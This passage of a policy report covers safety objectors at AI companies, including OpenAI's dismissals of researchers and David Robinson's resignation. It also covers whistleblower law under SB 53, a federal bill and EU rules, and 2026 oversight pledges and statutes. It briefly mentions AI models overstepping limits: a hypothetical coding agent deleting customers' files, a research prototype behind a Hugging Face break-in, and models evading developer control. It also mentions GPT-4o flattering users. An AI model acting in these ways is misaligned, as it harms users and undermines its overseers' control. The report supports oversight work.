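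- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning visible. He says he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with directors and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

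Retaliation is one reasonable explanation for the dismissals, and a search for a leak is another. Disappearing messages to an outsider would worry any company looking for a leak, and people who worked on the visibility of models' reasoning were natural suspects after an article on that subject. All three had also spoken publicly about AI risk in September. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that it allowed him to say so. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) found no reporting linking these comments to the dismissals.

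But the order of events doesn't clear OpenAI either. A thorough search of almost anyone's phone and email will turn up some breach of a strict policy, so it matters whom a company searches and whether it punishes everyone equally for what it finds. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, wrote that safety researchers should not be free to disclose any technical secret they like, but that whether such drastic action was justified depended heavily on the type of information. OpenAI could have described the type without revealing the information.

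The dismissals probably made other employees more cautious, whatever the reason for them. Colleagues who don't know which rule the three broke can't tell which conversations with METR are safe, so the careful ones will talk to METR less. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end or limit METR's work. That had not happened by 22 October, when METR announced new findings from its tests of OpenAI's monitoring.

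The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. In three and a half years there, he had overseen the safety reports for twelve major launches and led the drafting of the company's current safety framework, which gave him an unusually close view of how OpenAI uses safety evidence in launch decisions.

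Robinson wrote that OpenAI's "culture is broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his main argument, that the company's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the models become more capable. He praised his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thought rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted AI companies to copy the backup systems of nuclear plants and busy airports, which are meant to keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster, and he doubted that new rules or laws would be enough.

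OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. It had just cancelled a model and paused training of its most advanced systems, so Robinson left when the company was unusually cautious. But that caution followed serious incidents, which is the pattern he was criticising.

Robinson's case supports the explanation about release dates and hardly any of the others. The published accounts of his essay don't mention a manager who silenced or punished him for an objection, and TechCrunch reported no connection with the three dismissals that week. He had influence over the documents that accompanied each launch, but he came to believe that the pace mattered more. A board that looked only for retaliation would have missed this problem.

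### What outsiders don't see

All these cases came to light because someone left. When an engineer objects, a manager agrees and the team fixes the fault, there is usually no news story. Press reports are therefore a poor sample of what happens to objections, and they can make very different companies look the same. Here are two invented ones:

| In one year | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
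| Objections raised | 200 | 20 |
| Objections that changed something | 160 | 2 |
| Objections rejected | 40 | 18 |
| Objectors who left and said so publicly | 5 | 5 |

Company A acts on 80% of objections and Company B on 10%, and Company B's staff have mostly stopped raising them. A newspaper reader, however, would see five departures from each company. A third company, where everyone is too frightened to object, might have no public departures and look the best.

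Former employees and their employers also each give a one-sided account. People who leave choose what to tell, and they naturally describe their objections as important. The employer may have information about misconduct that privacy or employment law stops it from publishing. Former colleagues may also guess wrongly about each other's reasons for leaving. Kokotajlo suspected that many who left OpenAI in 2024 shared his fears, but he couldn't say why everyone had resigned.

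Some objections are wrong, as about nine in ten were in the earlier example. A manager who investigates an objection and rejects it has not sidelined the employee who raised it, provided the employee gets an answer and can object again next time.

### Data that would tell the explanations apart

Companies already hold most of the records that would help. To judge a particular departure, an investigator could look for the following:

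| Possible explanation | What the records would show if it is right |
|---|---|
| The company punished the objection | Others broke the same rule without objecting to anything and kept their jobs |
| The employee committed serious misconduct | The rule existed in writing beforehand, and the company has dismissed people with no history of objecting for the same breach |
| Managers rejected a weak objection | Experts who don't know who wrote it also find it weak |
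| The employee left for unrelated reasons | Similar staff who never objected leave at the same rate |
| The company reorganised for business reasons | Other teams changed in similar ways, and someone inherited the safety team's powers |

In the case of the three OpenAI researchers, the most useful information would be how many other employees used disappearing messages with outsiders and what happened to those employees. The dates of OpenAI's policies would also help, since the researchers say some rules were still being developed while they worked.

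A single case will rarely show whether a company treats objectors badly in general. Finding out requires comparing many objectors with colleagues who didn't object, matched on job, seniority and earlier performance ratings. Suppose 5% of the colleagues lose their jobs within two years and objecting doubles the risk to 10%. A study would need roughly 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

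No company has that many people who have formally opposed a launch. The 394 OpenAI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* come close to the required number, and a researcher with access to personnel records could follow their careers. Signing a letter with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than opposing a launch alone, so the results might understate the danger to people who object alone. A university or regulator could also combine confidential records from several companies.

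Even a good comparison would leave some doubt, because people who object may also be more willing to ignore other rules, and some may have planned to leave anyway. Evidence that employees were sidelined for objecting would be more convincing if the company treated objectors worse only when their objections threatened an important launch.

### Warning signs a board member could check

Directors can ask for these figures every year without waiting for such a study. It would be better to get them from internal audit than from the executives who run the launches.

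- **Exit rates.** Compare safety staff with other technical staff, and count transfers out of safety work as well as resignations. Small teams need patience. If 10% of staff normally leave each year, a team of 30 will lose six or more people in about 7% of years by chance alone. Losing eight or more would happen by chance in fewer than 1% of years.
- **Objections per launch.** A low number is as ambiguous here as at the US nuclear regulator, so run an anonymous survey after each launch as well. If a quarter of the team had serious doubts and nobody filed an objection, the company has a problem.
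- **Replies and changes.** Find out how many objections changed a product, how long the replies took and how many objectors never got one. Read a few of the rejected objections in full.
- **Later careers.** Two years after an objection, compare the objector's pay, rating and responsibilities with those of colleagues who had the same rating beforehand. A drop in rating straight after the objection deserves an explanation, especially if the same manager received the objection and gave the rating.
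- **Reorganisations.** When a safety team closes or its leader moves, ask for a list of its powers and unresolved objections, with the name of the person who now holds each one.
- **Contact with outsiders.** Check how often managers refuse requests to publish research or talk to external reviewers, and whether the rules are clear enough that two employees would interpret them the same way.

The company should also tell its directors before it dismisses anyone who has objected within the past year. The directors shouldn't automatically block the dismissal, because an objection can't excuse theft or harassment. But someone outside the objector's management chain should check how the company has treated other employees for the same conduct, and a director should speak to the objector alone.

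## Channels and legal protection for employees who object

An employee who objects has to choose whom to tell, and the law protects some choices much better than others. In California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, protection depends on the employee's job, the kind of danger they report and whom they tell.

### Dangers that break no law

American whistleblower law mainly protects workers who report that their employer has broken the law. An engineer who thinks the coding agent from earlier sections will destroy customers' files probably has no violation to report. California's general whistleblower law applies to every industry, but it covers only employees and only reports of violations, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI. New York's law also protects contractors, and it covers reports of a substantial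 and specific danger to public health or safety.

There is no single federal whistleblower law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that federal employees have for decades been able to report a "substantial and specific" danger, while laws for private companies mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. A NASA engineer who warns of a danger to the public therefore has protection that an OpenAI engineer may lack. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the law would have protected someone at OpenAI who had foreseen the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and told a government body.

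### The 2024 letter and OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 the more immediate obstacle was the contracts that companies asked staff to sign. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Platformer reported that the company was removing some of the harsher terms and had set up an anonymous hotline.

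Kokotajlo helped to organise the open letter of June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop threatening people's shares to enforce silence
- give current and former staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- let staff criticise the company openly, provided they protect trade secrets
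- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found in its July 2025 *AI Safety Index* that OpenAI was still the only one of seven leading developers to have published such a policy in full. Anthropic instead put its promises about raising concerns in its safety framework. The October 2024 version offered staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the framework, and said Anthropic would not use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

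OpenAI's policy covers more kinds of complaints, while Anthropic's promise about public criticism is closer to what the letter asked for. Either company can change its promises, as developers have changed others.

### What California's SB 53 protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, treats reports of violations differently from reports of danger.

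Any employee can report that the company has broken the law, including SB 53's own rules on safety frameworks, incident reports and false statements. This may be SB 53's most useful protection, because a company that ignores its published framework now gives staff a violation to report. But a framework that makes only vague commitments is hard to violate. Stelling and colleagues noted that many of the twelve frameworks they examined use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as a pause, and gave the frameworks a median overall score of 18%.

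Only a "covered employee" can report a danger that breaks no law. The law's text, as published by FindLaw, defines this as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this might include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. The definition probably excludes contractors, although companies often hire them to test models.

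The danger must also be to public health or safety, and must result from a "catastrophic risk". That means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
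- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

A cyberattack that a person directs the model to commit doesn't count, however large. The flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which could harm many users but would harm each one separately, wouldn't count either.

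If the company punishes an employee for a protected report, the employee can sue. The employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment, according to FindLaw's text of the retaliation rules. The company then has to prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way without the report. Before deciding whether to grant temporary relief during the case, the court has to consider whether colleagues would be frightened out of using their rights. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

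These rules would help in disputes like those at OpenAI, where outsiders could not tell punishment from ordinary discipline. The fines would help much less. According to LawAI, the maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. The law counts a developer as "large" if it earns more than $500 million a year, and $10,000 is 0.002% of that threshold.

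Lawmakers narrowed the bill late in the process. Early drafts covered a wider range of people, including contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The word "illusion" in that title goes too far, since the law gives some safety staff rights they didn't have before. Luskin (2025) also criticizes the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but credits it with protecting internal reports and making companies tell staff about their rights.

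### Where an employee can take a concern

The table applies to a covered employee at a large developer in California. Other employees have similar protection if they report a violation of the law, but not if they report only a danger.

| Recipient | What the employee may disclose | Who must answer | Protection for the employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Evidence of a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 | Nobody, unless company policy says so | Yes, with reasonable cause to believe it |
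| Anonymous channel | The same, if the employee believes it in good faith | The company, with an update every month | Yes, but only with reasonable cause |
| Board | The same | Nobody; directors receive the channel's reports and the company's responses every quarter | Probably, though the law doesn't name directors as recipients |
| State attorney general or a federal authority | The same, without telling the company first | Nobody | Yes, with reasonable cause |
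| Outside evaluator | What the company allows | Whoever the company's agreement names | None specific to evaluators |
| Press | What the company allows | Nobody | No explicit protection |

**Manager.** The employee should put the objection in writing and keep to the facts that support it. A dissent record like the one described earlier would be enough, and its date would help show that the objection came before any punishment.

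**Anonymous channel.** A covered employee may use the channel in good faith but can sue over retaliation only with reasonable cause for the belief they reported, which is a stricter test. An employee with an honest but weakly supported worry would have no claim under this part of the law if the company identified them and retaliated. LawAI warns that identifying them may be easy, especially if only a few people can use the channel, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid the company to try. Opening the channel to all staff and contractors would make anonymity more credible.

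**Board.** The quarterly report stops management from keeping every complaint from the directors. If a complaint accuses a director or officer, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. But an objection filed just after a report might not reach the directors for three months, and by then the coding agent would have been on sale for about five weeks. The company should send any objection to a pending launch to a board committee within days.

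The attorney general runs a whistleblower hotline and can refer calls to other agencies. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in if nobody has broken the law, and that SB 53 doesn't require the state to keep an outside report confidential. The law also doesn't define "federal authority," so the term may not include members of Congress. The official who takes the call also needs to understand the danger. As a first step, the attorney general's office planned to hire an AI expert, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*.

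**Outside evaluator.** SB 53 doesn't list evaluators among the people a covered employee may tell, so an engineer who shares confidential test results with METR depends on the company's permission, and the three researchers OpenAI dismissed say the rules were still changing while they worked. An employee can also seek advice without revealing secrets. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit, runs a service called Third Opinion that lets insiders put questions anonymously to independent experts they help choose. For example, an employee could ask whether a given failure rate would normally delay a launch, without naming the product.

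**Press.** Journalists can bring pressure that officials can't, as OpenAI's retreat over exit agreements showed. But an employee who gives them confidential material risks dismissal and a lawsuit, even if the danger is imminent. Anyone considering this would do well to see a lawyer first.

### The proposed federal law

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a US federal bill, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with supporters from both parties, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions.

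The bill covers reports of a breach of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It has no threshold of 50 casualties. Employees could report to a supervisor, a regulator, law enforcement or any member of Congress.

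Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. The remedies would include reinstatement, double the lost pay with interest, and legal costs. A company could not use a confidentiality agreement to take these rights away.

Here is how the two texts would probably treat some examples, though courts may read them differently:

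| The employee reports that... | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| the coding agent will destroy $20 million of customers' files | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| a chatbot encourages delusions in many separate users | Not covered | Perhaps, as a danger to public health |
| a model could help someone build a biological weapon | Covered, for safety staff | Covered, if the company failed to respond appropriately |
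| a spy could steal the model | Covered only if this could lead to a catastrophe or breaks the company's framework | Covered |
| the company is ignoring its own framework | Covered | Covered only if this also breaks federal law or leaves a serious danger unaddressed |

The first row matters to anyone who organises reviews because many objections to a launch concern ordinary harm to customers. Neither text would do much to protect employees who raise such objections, so they will still depend on company policy.

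Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find several gaps in it. The two articles share three writers who work on whistleblower policy, so they are closer to one opinion than two. However, many of the gaps are visible in the bill's text.

The phrase about failing to respond "appropriately" could let a company point to almost any response, however feeble, and argue that the employee had nothing to report. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase, so that the danger alone would be grounds for a report.

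The bill may also leave evaluators unprotected if the AI company doesn't pay them, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. METR took no payment from OpenAI, so its staff would apparently have had no protection against OpenAI. The proposed fix would cover anyone whom a company gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

The bill doesn't mention shares, which may be its most expensive gap, and courts have disagreed about how to treat them. Median pay for Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, and roughly half of it is in shares. An engineer out of work for a year would receive about $557,000 if double back pay covered only salary, and about $1.1 million if it also covered shares. Gitau and colleagues also want protection for employees on visas, who can lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their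 jobs.

Finally, the bill would make silencing agreements unenforceable but wouldn't forbid companies to write them. An employee who doesn't know that an agreement is void may still obey it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17 forbids using such agreements to impede reports to the commission, even if nobody stays silent because of them. One case in 2024 ended in an $18 million penalty. SB 53 already forbids developers to make contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting, though its fines are much smaller.

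In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions. All three were still proposals in August. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators then blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Congress does not appear to have passed the whistleblower protections since, but it often finishes the defence bill in December, so the final text is worth checking before relying on them.

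### Europe's broader protection

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws. The AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the Act itself from August 2026. The EU's AI Office opened a reporting channel in November 2025.

The directive covers contractors, job applicants, colleagues who help a whistleblower, and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days, and give feedback within three months. If an employee suffers harm after a report, the employer has to prove that the report was not the reason.

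The directive also protects people who go public if they have reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. It protects them too if they have good reason to expect that the authorities would fail to act or that reporting to them would lead to retaliation. Gitau and colleagues want similar conditions in the American bill, with an exception for classified information.

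Europe still ties protection to breaches of the law, but fewer safety concerns fall outside that protection there. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk may itself be a breach.

An American employee can send a report to the AI Office, and Transformer suggests that some might prefer to do so if they can't find an expert in the United States. But member states apply the directive through their own employment laws, so an engineer dismissed in San Francisco would probably struggle to use it against the company.

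### Whether internal channels prevent trouble

The best-known evidence comes from outside AI. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, which runs reporting systems for other firms.

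Companies whose staff used the system more later had fewer lawsuits and smaller fines and settlements. An increase of one standard deviation in reports, which is a large but not extreme difference between companies, was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% less paid in settlements over three years. One explanation is that managers who hear of a problem early can fix it before anyone sues.

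But the study has the same weakness as the one on banks' risk officers, because honest managers might both encourage complaints and break fewer rules. The companies also all used the same provider, and many internal reports concern matters such as a colleague's conduct.

The study is also limited as evidence for AI companies because the outcomes it measures are lawsuits and fines, which usually follow harm or lawbreaking. These outcomes are weak evidence of whether a hotline would stop a dangerous but legal launch. The study still gives directors good reason not to treat a rise in reports as bad news, and to worry if a large company receives hardly any.

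### Protecting secrets without silencing staff

Companies have a strong argument against a general right to publish, because nobody can take a secret back if the engineer who published it turns out to be wrong. At the false-alarm rate in the earlier invented example, a company whose objectors all published their evidence would lose about nine secrets for each warning about a truly harmful launch.

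This argument is much weaker when an employee tells someone who will keep the secret. The 2024 letter itself accepted that companies may protect trade secrets, so most of the disagreement is about who else may hear them. A company can settle this in advance by naming recipients to whom staff may disclose anything relevant to safety.

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already protects people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. Like other whistleblower laws, it doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law.

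Companies could also handle an employee's objection the way Brundage and colleagues propose handling audits. In their proposal, a few members of an audit team would visit the company's premises to see the most sensitive material, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report, and the public would receive a redacted one. Similarly, a few people could see the technical evidence behind an objection, while everyone else received a plain statement of the dispute.

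A company may choose pre-approved recipients who are sympathetic to it, and an evaluator that depends on the company for access may hesitate to press a complaint. The list should therefore include at least one recipient the company did not choose, such as the attorney general. Recipients also need a way to act on what they hear.

For the coding agent, the company could put these terms in every employee's and contractor's agreement before the review begins:

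1. You may tell the board's risk committee, the state attorney general and two named people at an outside evaluator anything relevant to a serious danger, including trade secrets. You may not copy the model itself.
2. The committee will reply within ten working days, and before the launch if your objection concerns the launch.
3. The company will not try to identify anyone who reports anonymously.
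4. The company will not cancel your shares, or stop you from selling them when others can, because you made a report.
5. If the committee rejects your objection, you may say publicly that you objected, what kind of harm you expect and that the company disagrees. You may not reveal technical details.

The fifth term goes beyond what SB 53 or the federal bill would require. It would let customers and regulators know that a dispute exists and ask the company about it, without giving a competitor anything useful.

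## What pledges and laws now require

A company can withdraw the terms it offers its own staff, so it matters what outsiders can hold it to. By early December 2026, six American companies had pledged to hire outside auditors. California and the European Union already had binding rules for frontier developers, and New York's were due to start on 1 January 2027. None of these pledges or laws requires a company to get a reviewer's approval before a launch.

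### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document describes four layers of controls and audits:

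1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and after release, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats. It also keeps models from breaking into systems.
2. **An internal team.** This team checks that the controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** This outsider independently assesses whether the controls and monitoring work.
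4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

This is close to the three lines model that banks use. Directors would hear directly from the auditors as well as from executives. The controls apply during training, so they would also cover models that were never meant for release, such as the OpenAI research prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in.

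The accord's wording is weak, however, saying only that companies "should implement" the four layers. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency report, overstates this by saying that the document mandates them. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding". The signers accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

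The Federal Trade Commission could still act against a company that breaks the pledge, because it can treat a broken public promise as deceptive. But Duball noted that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

The auditor's task is also narrow, because the auditor only assesses whether controls are "operating as intended" and the company decides what it intends. Suppose the company behind the coding agent from earlier sections intends its monitoring to catch half of all unauthorised deletions. A reviewer of the launch would ask whether half is enough, but an auditor could give the company a clean report after confirming that the monitoring catches half.

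The company also chooses its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. Published accounts of the accord describe no requirement to link audits to launches or to publish the findings. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, are not among the six signers.

Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He named no members and gave no details of its powers.

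### The dates agreed in December

The accord set no deadlines. On 3 December the six companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, appears in xAI's place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company committed to:

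| What each company agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene its independent board committee to check whether it is complying | January 2027 |

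The board review is the least firm of these commitments. The White House wrote that each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies must hire auditors by a fixed date, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The order of the dates is also awkward. The auditors arrive a month before the companies must have standards, so at first they may have little to audit against. If they use January to help write the standards, they will later be judging their own work. The board committee may meet on the day the standards are due, too early to learn whether anyone follows them.

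Some companies will barely have to change. Anthropic already has evaluators from METR in its offices and is working with Accenture, so it could probably meet the auditor deadline with arrangements it made in October. Hiring an auditor would be a bigger change for a company that has never let an outsider see its internal controls.

The commitments don't include naming the auditor or publishing its findings. Anyone checking in February whether a company has kept its commitments will have to ask who the auditor is, which systems the contract covers, when the first report is due and whether the board committee has met. A company that has kept them should be able to answer all four questions without revealing a trade secret.

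### California's SB 53

California's law is binding, but it mostly requires companies to publish what they do. It applies to developers that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year
- publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, with a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and of how far outside evaluators took part
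- send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. It must also describe how the company uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. The law doesn't set a minimum standard for either the review or the outside assessment. A company whose outside evaluators had two days and no access to internal records could apparently comply by describing that arrangement accurately.

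The duty to follow the framework has more force because it makes a voluntary promise legally binding, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation if the attorney general sues. But what the duty requires depends on the framework's exceptions. If OpenAI's framework promised without exception that its Safety Advisory Group would review every launch, skipping that review would probably break California law. The version that Stelling and colleagues examined let OpenAI's leaders decide without the group, so skipping the review might not break the law.

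The law's effect will depend partly on how officials apply it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, concludes that the way California implements the law will affect how other states and countries govern AI.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers large developers on much the same terms as California's. Developers must publish and follow a framework, as in California, but must report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

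The version of the act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An engineer who thought a model was that dangerous could have told executives that launching it would be illegal. The final version lacks this rule, so the engineer would instead have to find a breach of the company's own framework or of a reporting duty.

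Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires. Of the three states, Illinois comes closest to the external auditor in the White House accord, but it makes the audit a legal duty.

A yearly audit can show whether a company follows its framework in practice, including in launches that nobody outside the company noticed. It is less useful for a pending launch, because a company may release about three models between audits. An auditor might discover in December that the company ignored a failed test in March, and by then customers would have been using the model for nine months.

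The audit could still influence the next launch, because executives would know that someone will read the records. This works only if the auditor sees more than policies. A company could use the same auditor for Illinois and for the accord. But readers of either report should check which standard the auditor applied, because a control can operate "as intended" and still fall short of what the company promised in its framework.

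### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act applies to models offered in Europe wherever their developers are based. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

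The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a detailed way to show that they meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it does.

Under the code, a company may release a model only if it has first judged the systemic risks acceptable. It must consider at least four kinds of risk: large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company makes this judgment itself, but it must explain its reasoning in a report to the EU's AI Office. The report is normally due by release, though the office may allow up to 15 more business days if the company is acting in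 good faith and has sent an interim version.

The code is also more specific than the American laws about outsiders. In addition to its own tests, a signatory has to have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. They must have:

- expertise in the risk and experience of testing models
- adequate security for the information they receive
- an agreement to protect the company's commercial secrets, if they need access to them

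The company has to give its evaluators adequate access, information and time. People can disagree about what is adequate, and the company still chooses the evaluators.

One of two exceptions lets a company do without external evaluators if it finds no qualified ones after a proper search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can test a frontier model, so companies may often use this exception in good faith.

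A company can also skip outside evaluations if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a reference model whose risks are already well understood. That saves evaluators from repeating the same work on a minor update. But the reference model may not have been safe enough, which is also a weakness of OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor. The company also has to judge whether the new model is as safe before outsiders have tested it.

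After release, signatories give some independent evaluators free access to the model so they can keep testing it, and promise not to sue them for good-faith work.

The code's governance rules also resemble the three lines model. The company has to say who manages systemic risk, who supports and monitors that work, who oversees it, and who gives the board independent assurance (for example, a head of internal audit). A company with only a safety team would have trouble filling all four roles with different people.

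The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, have independent experts evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The rules side by side

| | White House accord | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
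|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Six companies that signed | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Large developers, much as in California | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| Inside or outside review | Both | Inside; the company must disclose how far outsiders took part | Inside, much as in California | Both, with two exceptions for outsiders |
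| Before or after launch | Not tied to launches | Report due by release | Much as in California | Before release, then continued testing |
| Who picks the reviewer | The company | The company | The company | The company, from qualified evaluators; the Commission can also appoint experts |
| Who sees the findings | A board committee | The public, in summary; the state, for internal use | The public, in summary; a state office | The AI Office; the public sometimes gets a summary |
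| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

The penalties differ far more than the duties. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the European penalty of 3% would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum of $1 million for one violation. In the earlier invented example, delaying the coding agent by two weeks would cost $2 million, so a company concerned only with money might prefer to pay California's fine. It would have a financial reason to accept the delay if it expected the Commission to impose the European penalty.

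Courts can also make companies pay after something goes wrong. Duball mentions a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, under a California computer crime law. Such a case can't force a review of a launch that has already happened, but it may make directors more interested in reviewing the next one.

None of these rules is aimed at the most likely harm from the coding agent, which is deleting customers' files. That would fall far short of California's definition of a catastrophic risk. It probably wouldn't count as a systemic risk in Europe either, unless the deletions were a sign that people were losing control of the model. The accord's controls might cover an agent that gained access to files it wasn't supposed to touch, but not one that deleted files after a customer carelessly clicked "approve".

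### Early access for the US government

In June 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for testing models before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) calls the framework secretive and says developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release.

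The White House later sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The framework is officially voluntary, but *AI #179 Part 2*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, treats it as mandatory in practice. Mowshowitz may be right, since the government is an important customer and has other ways to pressure a company that refuses.

Under this arrangement, unlike the accord, the review happens before launch and the company doesn't pick the reviewer. But an intelligence agency is unlikely to publish much of what it learns, and it will probably look hardest for dangers to national security. An employee worried about customers' files, or about a chatbot that encourages delusions, can't expect the agency to raise the problem.

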